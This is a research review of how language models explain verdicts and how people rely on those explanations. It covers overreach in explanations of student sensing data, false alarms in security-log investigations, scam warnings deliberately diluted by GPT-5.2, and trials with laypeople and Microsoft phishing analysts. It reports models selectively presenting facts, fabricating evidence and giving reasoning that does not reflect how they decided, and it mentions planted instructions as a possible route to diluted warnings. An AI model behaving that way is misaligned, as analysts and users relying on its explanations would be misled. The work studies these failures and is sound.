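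The researchers also varied the prompt. In the "open" prompt, they asked the model what may have contributed to the unusual day, and also asked it to separate observations from interpretations and flag weak or missing evidence. In the "bounded" prompt, they turned such reminders into rules. The model had to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause it could not trace to the data, treat blanks as missing data and hedge where the evidence was weak. Three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explained each day at every level under both prompts, producing 14,922 explanations (829 × 3 × 2 × 3).

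Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The overreach score is the share answered "yes", so 0 is best and 1 is worst. The questions fall into five groups:

| Group | Questions | Examples of overreach | Average under the open prompt, by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 3 | Naming a cause the records do not support; treating a coincidence as a cause | 0.295–0.394 |
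| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as clear or likely; generalising from three days | 0.232–0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring burnout, distress or illness | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Ignoring a gap in the data, or reading it as "nothing happened" | 0.017–0.035 |
| Timing | 4 | Citing a later event as the cause of an earlier one | About 0 |

The models generally described the data correctly and in the right order, then added a reason such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. These are the overall scores under the open prompt and then the bounded one:

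| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

A score of 0.214 means the judge answered "yes" to about 3.4 of the 16 questions, and 0.080 means about 1.3. The scores are low partly because the four timing questions almost never applied. Without them, 0.214 would be about 0.29. The bounded prompt cut GPT-5-nano's overreach by roughly 60%, but Qwen's by only 6–18%. For Llama, it raised overreach slightly at some levels of evidence, although the scores there were already close to zero.

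More evidence helped less than one might expect. Under the open prompt, the scores at levels 1, 2 and 3 were:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123, 0.117, 0.123 | 0.123, 0.023, 0.016 | 0.131, 0.123, 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175, 0.175, 0.159 | 0.177, 0.143, 0.144 | 0.169, 0.151, 0.090 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.211, 0.208, 0.223 | 0.193, 0.213, 0.215 | 0.194, 0.207, 0.200 |

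GPT-5-nano did not improve on any dataset, and under the bounded prompt its score rose with each level of evidence on all three. On GLOBEM, for example, it went from 0.064 to 0.087 to 0.089. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a deadline or a class timetable gives a model material for a plausible story without showing that the story is true. They think the riskiest cases are those with enough evidence to suggest a cause but not enough to establish it.

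Llama's very low scores do not necessarily mean that it reasoned more carefully. The rubric measures only overreach, so a model that lists the numbers without trying to explain them gets a 0, the best possible score.

One published case shows a different kind of failure. A student's record listed 25.67 hours of sleep in a day and marked this as unusually poor sleep, evidently a data error. According to the researchers' summary, GPT-5-nano wrote that the value was unusual for this student and then offered possible explanations. The judge marked it down for unsupported causes, but none of the 16 questions covers whether the record itself makes sense.

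There are two reasons to be careful with the exact scores. First, two of the researchers rated 100 explanations by hand and agreed in 75 of them on whether there was any overreach, but they report only their agreement with each other, not with the judge. Second, the rubric counts even a hedged guess such as "may reflect fatigue" as overreach if nothing in the records points to fatigue. That seems right for a message telling a student about her own mood, but a SOC analyst may want "this may be a backup" as a suggestion of what to check next, so the same score could mean less harm in a SOC.

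### Larger models and security logs

The audit tested three small models. A larger model might follow the bounded prompt better, or it might write a more convincing story from the same thin evidence. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted many false premises in the claims experiment, but that experiment did not vary the amount of evidence.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on system logs from 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. The models had to write out their deliberation before each verdict. Their explanations of correctly identified attacks scored lowest on alert triage and highest on lateral movement (an intruder's moves from one machine to another). Because these scores cover only correctly identified attacks, a model that misses most attacks can still score well. GPT-5 scored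 a perfect 5.00 on lateral movement, but it found only 2 of the 24 instances in the processed version of the logs.

The false alarms are more informative about thin evidence, because in these cases the models wrote explanations for attacks that had not happened. In the triage task, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 134 of 166 harmless log chunks as malicious, and GPT-5 flagged 15. The researchers read the 19 false alarms, across all tasks, that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, and in 17 on the order of events. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence". GPT-5 noted that the same task ran a file whose name implied that it deleted security archives. Such a name is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show what the file did.

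These stories also depended on the log format. Some scenarios were available both as raw logs and in a processed form that lists which program acted on which object. Of 75 false alarms on these scenarios, only one appeared with both formats. If the events had pointed strongly to an attack, changing the format should not have made almost every false alarm disappear. The models also seldom made the same mistakes, so a second model's disagreement could be a useful warning.

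Adding background documents is a common remedy for thin evidence. Ng and Milani Fard (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, argue that it often makes explanations of malware worse. They started from 1,702 reports by VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and had models explain them with and without passages retrieved from 26 documents on attack techniques and malware. They compared the results using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning between two texts:

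| Model | No retrieval | Smaller search model | Larger search model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS (21B) | 0.8407 | 0.8184 | 0.8493 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8617 | 0.8583 | 0.8582 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0000 | 0.8778 | 0.9047 |

Retrieval lowered three of the four scores for GPT OSS and DeepSeek-R1. But every comparison used GPT-5.1's explanation without retrieval as the reference text, which is why that explanation scores exactly 1. The scores therefore measure how closely each text resembles GPT-5.1's, and a more accurate explanation could score lower. Ng and Milani Fard also write that differences of 0.01–0.02 are meaningful, and only one of the three drops, from 0.8407 to 0.8184, is that large. They had also deliberately let loosely related passages through. They suggest that generic descriptions of malware distract a model from the report it was given, which is plausible and fits GPT-5-nano's results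 in the audit, but their experiment is weak support for it.

### Real clues with the wrong meaning

Besides making claims with no record behind them, an explanation can cite real evidence and misinterpret it. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with VEXA, a testbed that explains warnings about scam messages. A detector classifies the message, and a standard attribution method finds the words that contributed most to the result. GPT-5.2 then writes an explanation. It either works without these words (ungrounded), cites them as signs of danger (risk-aligned), or cites them but presents them as harmless (risk-diluting).

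In an example from An and colleagues, a message says that a bank account has been suspended and that the reader must update the account details immediately. The risk-aligned explanation describes such urgent demands as a common phishing tactic. The risk-diluting explanation cites the same suspension and update request but says they may reflect a routine security procedure. An and colleagues call this a grounding illusion, meaning that the explanation refers to the detector's real evidence but weakens its warning.

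They used 18 scam messages, nine with explanations that kept the warning and nine with explanations that diluted it. Each of 28 people rated nine explanations from 1 to 5 and saw only the message and the explanation. The published ratings split the three basic conditions into six, because some diluted explanations did not use the detector's words and some explanations had an adapted tone:

| Warning | Detector's words supplied | Helpfulness | Clarity | Perceived grounding | Appropriateness | Reasoning support |
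|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.96 | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| Kept | Yes | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.89 | 4.14 | 3.92 |
| Kept | Yes, adapted tone | 4.07 | 4.24 | 3.74 | 4.38 | 4.05 |
| Diluted | No | 2.68 | 3.24 | 3.03 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| Diluted | Yes | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.66 | 3.22 | 3.14 |
| Diluted | Yes, adapted tone | 2.71 | 3.49 | 3.22 | 3.17 | 2.90 |

The diluted explanations that cited the detector's words scored 3.66 for perceived grounding but 3.00 for helpfulness. Among raters who saw both versions, dilution lowered helpfulness by 1.41 points and perceived grounding by 0.39. The fall in perceived grounding was not statistically significant, but there were so few raters that the true fall could be almost a full point (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.94 to a rise of 0.16).

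"Illusion" is a strong word for this result. Raters scored grounding by how far an explanation referred to specific cues in the message, and the diluted explanations did refer to them, so a fairly high rating was correct. The raters also marked these explanations down for helpfulness, so many of them evidently noticed a problem. But they rated helpfulness by how well the explanation showed "why the message is risky", and that wording hinted that the message was risky. Someone who opens a suspicious email at work gets no such hint. The study does show that an explanation can score fairly well on grounding and still mislead, so a team that audits its tool only for citations would miss the problem.

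The researchers told GPT-5.2 to dilute the warnings and checked by hand that it had, so the study does not show how often warnings are diluted in practice. They suggest that this could happen in a real tool through instructions planted in a message, a tone tuned to reassure users, or drift in the model's wording, but they did not measure any of these.

Automated judges also missed problems in some explanations. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same explanations, nine or fewer in each condition. They rated diluted explanations that cited the detector's words lower than people did, at 1.00 and 1.50 for helpfulness. But they gave 3.89 and 4.22 to the diluted explanations written without those words, which people had rated lowest of all at 2.68.

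### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that a model's step-by-step reasoning can sound plausible but leave out what drove its answer.

More recent work, including the citation experiments by Wallat and colleagues and by Khan and Bhuyan, has found related failures without settling how common they are. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning in 240 cases where two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, had ended up supporting a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, it chose to present supporting information selectively, leave out contrary evidence or misrepresent facts. In about 12%, it fabricated evidence, almost always when the model had been prompted to write an article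 supporting the claim. These are shares of failed answers, so they do not show how often doubts are left out of typical answers. But an analyst who sees only a confident final paragraph would not know that the reasoning before it was uncertain.

The reasoning text may not reflect how the model reached its verdict either. In the security benchmark, the models cited the name "clear_logs" as a reason for suspicion, but only a rerun with an innocuous task name would show whether the verdict depended on it.

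The scam study suggests that readers cannot make up for this by reading carefully. Among explanations that kept the warning, raters scored grounding at 3.96 when GPT-5.2 had not seen the detector's words and 3.89 when it had. GPT-5.2 can find suspicious phrases in a message by itself, and the resulting explanation looks just as well grounded even though GPT-5.2 had no information about what triggered the detector.

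### What a gate can catch

A gate that counts records would have done little to reduce the overreach in the audit, because it opens as records accumulate and GPT-5-nano overreached about as much at the highest level of evidence as at the lowest. The gate would also have counted the 25.67 hours of sleep as sleep data. An ordinary program that rejects impossible values would have caught that error before the data reached any model.

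A sufficiency check should work better, as long as it tests whether the evidence can answer the same question as the explanation. The students' records are enough to show whether activity was low on Tuesday, but usually not why. The tool could then describe the day and say that the cause is unknown.

Sentence checks can remove "the student was stressed" because no record entails it. "Low activity may reflect stress" is harder to catch, because "may" makes the claim so weak that a checker could reasonably accept it, but the reader will still think of stress. A designer therefore needs a separate rule for hypotheses, such as showing one only with the record that would confirm it or rule it out. Names of files and tasks need a similar rule. The log entails that a task called "clear_logs" ran, but a claim that it deleted anything should require a record of the deletion.

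Diluted warnings would pass a count of records and a check for citations. Entailment doesn't separate the two versions well either, because the words "suspended" and "update" entail neither a phishing attack nor a routine security procedure. A simpler test is whether the explanation supports the verdict it accompanies. Ji and colleagues' program already rejects text that contradicts the recorded decision. But An and colleagues used only messages that the detector had classified correctly. When a detector is wrong, text that contradicts its verdict may be the most useful thing on the screen, so a tool should probably show the analyst the disagreement instead of deleting the text.

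None of these checks detects an unfaithful explanation. Rerunning the tool without the cited evidence can detect one, but a single rerun may mislead if another record would have produced the same verdict.

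## Do generated explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A written explanation can persuade an analyst to accept a verdict, which is useful only if the verdict is right. It helps the analyst tell right verdicts from wrong ones only if it raises acceptance of right verdicts more than acceptance of wrong ones. Most experiments on this have tested members of the public on questions with known answers.

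### What a fair test needs

A fair test includes both right and wrong answers from the AI, shows some people the answers without explanations, and reports acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. If a is the share of right answers that people accept and w is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then w is the rate of over-reliance, 1 − a is the rate of under-reliance, and the gap a − w measures how well people tell the two kinds of answer apart. The gap is 0 for someone who accepts everything, and 0 on average for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

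Accuracy alone can hide a gap of 0. If the AI is right in a share r of cases and each question has two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of an AI's answers, right and wrong answers alike. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8 points (9 gained on right answers, 1 lost on wrong ones), even though they are no better at spotting errors. If the AI is right half the time, the same explanation doesn't change their accuracy. This is why several of the experiments below use an AI that is wrong on half the questions.

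Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that much of the earlier evidence in favour of explanations came from studies where people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but the AI did better still by itself. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

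Bansal and colleagues gave 1,626 people an AI about as accurate as they were. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

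*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether a response offered a good justification for its answer. Responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the ratings were below 3. Participants valued having a justification, but their ratings of the explanations did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

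### Exam problems that readers could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants would rarely be able to solve. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned an extra $0.25 for each correct judgement.

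The researchers assigned people at random to five groups, with a stated 25 in each:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full reasoning text, which it had produced before answering.
- The third saw a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini.
- The fourth saw a one-sided explanation. A different model, DeepSeek V3, received the answer with an instruction to explain why it was correct, even when it was wrong.
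- The fifth saw arguments from DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer.

The main measure is "false trust", which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It differs from w, the rate of over-reliance. The published results contain enough detail to compare both:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (w) | Gap, in points | False trust |
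|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

The group that saw no explanation did worst on false trust, while the group that saw one-sided explanations did worst on over-reliance. People with one-sided explanations accepted 132 answers, of which 58 were wrong. People without explanations accepted 110, of which 52 were wrong. The group with one-sided explanations therefore accepted 6 more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones, so errors made up a smaller share of the answers it accepted. (The percentages imply 24 people rather than 25 in the groups that saw no explanation or saw both sides.)

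In general,

false trust = (1 − r) × w / ((1 − r) × w + r × a)

When half the AI's answers are right, this becomes w / (w + a), so false trust falls whenever a rises proportionally more than w. False trust also depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If R1 had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 4.5% without explanations and 4.0% with one-sided ones. Even with these low figures, people would still have accepted more than half of the AI's errors.

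When a SOC manager opens a case that an analyst closed on the tool's advice, false trust gives the likelihood that the advice was wrong. To estimate how many of the tool's mistakes analysts will catch, the manager needs w. Neither measure accounts for right answers that people reject, so a team also needs to measure a.

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning text and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but their results show the reverse. They suggest that the group without explanations did so badly because its members knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, random assignment should have given every group about the same knowledge, so if the other groups really were better at telling them apart, the explanations must have helped.

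The paper also concludes that arguments on both sides were the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning text did just as well on this, with the same 21-point gap. Readers of the full reasoning accepted more answers of both kinds, which is worse if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, and better if it does less.

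Each group produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, too few to settle much. The rise from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided explanations is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18, even if each judgement counts as independent. The researchers' regression doesn't test this difference, because it compares the other groups only with the one that saw both sides. Two of its twelve comparisons of people's judgements are statistically significant. People who saw both sides judged more accurately than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). But the researchers' intervals for both differences in the plain percentages include zero.

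The evidence for showing both sides is therefore promising but weak, and it isn't obvious why showing both would work. In the published example, R1's answer was right, and the case against it listed mistakes someone might make, such as a sign error or a forgotten factor of one half, but none from the solution itself. Such a list may reduce acceptance mainly by reminding readers that answers can be wrong. Bansal and colleagues saw something similar in a pilot with beer reviews. Highlighting the evidence for both possible verdicts led to less over-reliance than highlighting it only for the AI's verdict, but the one-sided highlights gave better results overall.

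Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided explanations got the most positive responses (83.0%), although DeepSeek V3 wrote them afterwards and had no part in producing the answer. R1's actual reasoning text got the fewest (56.5%). When participants called the reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted it 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. A vendor that asked users which explanations satisfied them might well choose the format with which users accepted the most wrong answers.

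### Links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with easier material. In August 2024 they gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. The response contained the answer alone, the answer with an explanation, the answer with three links to sources, or all of these. Every participant saw each format once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and never learned which answers were right. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

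ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity, a search tool built on language models, supplied the links. To get an explanation of a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. They report that these explanations resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they asked it only the question.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
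|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. The first increase is well established (p = 0.002), but the second is less certain because a simple calculation on 308 judgements per condition gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way. False trust, as Palod and colleagues measure it, fell slightly from 53.8% to 51.4%. The evidence that explanations increase reliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they increase over-reliance.

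People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. For most people, the wrong answer to these questions was the plausible one, and many participants would have given it without any AI. Acceptance is therefore an imperfect measure of over-reliance, since it counts people who already agreed with the AI along with those it misled. A stricter experiment would record each person's answer before showing the AI's, then count how many people switched from right to wrong. The comparison between conditions still holds because every condition used the same questions.

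Adding links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. No other addition clearly did both. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the answer shown was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. People who open links may also be more careful in other ways, so opening the link may not explain the whole difference. Tasks in which people opened a link took an average of 2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08 for the others, and an analyst with hundreds of alerts would notice the extra minute.

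These links were real and relevant, and their contents were mostly accurate. A security tool that attached the wrong record could produce worse results, particularly if analysts find answers more credible just because sources are there, as some participants wrote that they did.

The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates. They would then have answered 77% of questions correctly with explanations and links, 75% with explanations alone, 71% with links alone and 65% with neither. Links alone would no longer be the best format, because people who saw only links rejected more of the right answers than people who saw explanations. When a tool is very accurate, under-reliance can therefore cause more wrong answers than over-reliance, although this count ignores the greater harm of a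 missed attack.

Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference. People could have found the contradictions using only the text on the screen, but most either didn't check or ignored the result.

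Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When participants saw a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. With an explanation, 27.6% did, and participants' confidence in their own answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. For an analyst, the drop in follow-up questions may matter more than the rise in acceptance, because the next question, such as whether anything on the server runs the library, often exposes a bad verdict.

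### Explanations that restate the data

In both experiments, the explanation gave people new information, such as a worked solution or a population figure. Many explanations in analysts' tools only restate the on-screen records in sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of this kind with 320 people.

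Half of the participants judged whether a student would pass a class, and the other half judged whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group in each half saw only this. Three other groups in each half also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote from the same table, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

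The explanations did not detectably change accuracy (p = 0.44). They did affect how often people followed the AI, with the clearest increase coming from the neutral version (p = 0.03). The researchers had predicted that more persuasive language would increase reliance and lower accuracy, but neither happened. Reliance tapered off with the extreme version, which also used exaggerated and manipulative language and may have put readers off. Toning down the prose in a security tool would therefore not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since the neutral version raised acceptance most.

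If people had followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy should have risen a little, because the AI was right more often than wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy stays level only if acceptance rises more than twice as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. A later analysis by Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups was on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and report it only in outline, so it needs to be replicated. It is still the best sign in these experiments that explanations can make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and not just more likely to accept the AI's predictions.

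In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on explanations that restate data, using language models in place of human readers. An ordinary statistical program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and an attribution method scored how much each input contributed to the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these scores into explanations of the kind that an earlier study had rated above 4 out of 5 for quality. The same two models, given the inputs and scores, then acted as judges and performed tasks with and without the explanations.

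| Judge's task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how a forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast uses normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
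| Recognise that a forecast uses falsified inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The placebo was an explanation of a different week's forecast, so it should have been useless, but judges who received it did about as well as those who received the genuine explanation. Lukassen and colleagues report that both kinds raised the judges' confidence, from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the genuine explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. They conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, made the judges more confident. This fits what is known about people, but the evidence is thin. The increase with the placebo just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment the explanation did not significantly raise confidence beyond the effect of the numbers.

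The broader claim that the explanations did not improve accuracy is also less certain than it sounds. In three of the first four experiments, judges did slightly better with explanations, and the intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit. Judges with no explanation scored 41.7% in the first experiment and 45.0% in the second, although the task and the information were the same. Random variation between experiments was therefore as large as the effects the researchers were looking for.

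The result for falsified inputs is much clearer (p = 0.0003). The researchers altered the past consumption figures so that cold weeks had implausibly low use and warm weeks implausibly high use, then ran the forecasting program again. The explanations described these inputs as though they made sense, and judges noticed the problem half as often with explanations as without them. To compare this result with the others, we can count calling a forecast "reliable" as accepting it. Explanations raised acceptance of forecasts with normal inputs from 95.0% to 98.3%, and of forecasts with falsified inputs from 70% to 85%, so the gap between the two fell from 25 points to about 13.

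This result comes from language models, so it applies directly to tools in which one model reviews another's verdict. It supports Tsegai and colleagues' decision to hide the first model's reasoning from its reviewer in AIDA. It can't replace a test with people, who get tired, try to finish a queue, and may respond differently to fluent text.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a more hopeful account of why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. They argued that people decide whether checking an answer is worth the effort. If reading and verifying an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, people skip it and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier, and many disappointing experiments may have used explanations that didn't.

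The newer studies mostly fit this account. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, sentences that repeated information from the table above them, such as a student's study hours, did not improve accuracy. Such sentences save the reader no effort. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links reduced over-reliance, and a link to a page with the right figure saves a lot of effort. Contradictions also reduced over-reliance, and a reader can find them without leaving the page.

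The exam problems allow a closer test, because people said before seeing each of the AI's answers whether they could solve the problem. An explanation should help most when someone could almost solve it. Someone who already knows the answer has little use for help, and someone who is lost cannot follow the steps. These are the shares of correct judgements by Palod and colleagues' participants:

| Shown with the answer | Said they knew the answer | Thought they might solve it with longer | Said it was beyond them |
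|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People in the middle column gained about 14 to 17 points with the three formats other than the summary, but only about 4 with the summary. In the published example, the summary gives the result "after performing the necessary calculations" and omits the steps that a reader could have checked. The full reasoning and the one-sided explanation both show those steps. This suggests that a shorter explanation can be quicker to read but harder to check.

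Some results in the table fit less well. People who could not solve a problem at all also did better with most explanations, although they should have been unable to verify them. Perhaps wrong solutions look clumsier even to a reader who cannot find the mistake. The figures come from small subgroups, and the columns group people by their own estimate of their ability, so the table is more useful for suggesting ideas than for proving them.

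The effort of checking also doesn't explain why people accept more answers when an explanation offers nothing to check. The explanation must have some other effect too, such as making further work seem unnecessary, which the fall in follow-up questions suggests. The same explanation could then make an answer easier to check but the reader less likely to check it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people shown a wrong answer opened links in 27.9% of cases without an explanation and 22.1% with one, a small difference that is consistent with this effect but may be due to chance.

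In an analyst's tool, what an explanation says therefore matters more than whether there is one. For the flagged server, a paragraph about what attackers could do with the flaw gives the analyst nothing to check, and probably makes them more likely to accept the verdict whether or not it is right. An explanation that the web service loaded the library this morning, with a link to the process record, lets the analyst check in a few seconds. This helps only if the analyst opens the record. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants would not have done so, but people who investigate alerts for a living may behave differently.

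The falsified electricity data point to the case that could do the most harm. If the inventory lists the wrong version of the library, a model that explains the verdict from the inventory will report that version as the one on the server. The explanation will be consistent and match its source, so the analyst wouldn't find the error by looking for contradictions or checking the citation. The analyst would need an independent record, such as the version reported by the running program, but would have less reason to look for one after reading a satisfactory explanation.

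## How do professionals respond when an AI verdict comes with reasons?

Security analysts check claims for a living, so they might resist a bad explanation better than the members of the public who take part in most experiments. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most direct test of this. Bono's employer, Microsoft, had 167 professional analysts judge emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. Some analysts had help from an AI agent that the company was about to release.

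### A queue of 25 emails

Each analyst marked 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. Every email came with a folder containing a screenshot, the message text, a list of its web addresses, pictures of the pages they led to, and any attachments in a safe form. Microsoft assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The "Control" group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 people) saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious first. The agent's verdict appeared on the screen, and a text file in the folder gave its reasons.
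- The "Blind" group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

The emails came from a set of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create the errors himself. To make a false all-clear, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification that the agent had written for a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a malicious email posing as a Microsoft 365 message was given the reasons written for a genuine one. He made ten false all-clears and five false alarms, and checked that no detail in the borrowed text obviously conflicted with the email, so the false reasons were plausible.

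In each queue, the agent's verdicts were correct for four malicious and 19 harmless emails and wrong for one of each. Microsoft told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which exactly matched its accuracy in each queue. Analysts scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Those who completed the task in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their accuracy and speed.

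### Analysts accepted false all-clears

These are the shares of emails that analysts called malicious:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group | Aware group | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% | +6 |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% | +6 |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% | −21 |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 83% | 54% | −29 |

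When the AI agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI (p = 0.001). When it wrongly flagged a safe email, analysts erred 54% of the time, compared with 48% without AI, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.568). A "not malicious" verdict made analysts much more willing to clear an email, whether or not it was safe, while a "malicious" verdict had little detectable effect.

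Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, but this is uncertain because each analyst saw only one false alarm. By a simple calculation, the 6-point rise is compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 25, while the effect of a false all-clear is between 12 and 46 points. The trial shows clearly that false all-clears misled analysts, but it doesn't show that false alarms left them unaffected.

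Accepting an all-clear was also sensible. If 95% of all-clears are right, accepting one earns 0.95 points on average and rejecting it earns 0.20, even though correctly flagging a malicious email earns four points. An analyst who copied all 25 verdicts without opening a folder would have scored 35 of the 40 available points. The published error rates imply an average of about 33 for the Aware group and 29 for the Control group. So analysts with the agent did better than analysts alone and slightly worse than the agent alone, as in many of the older studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

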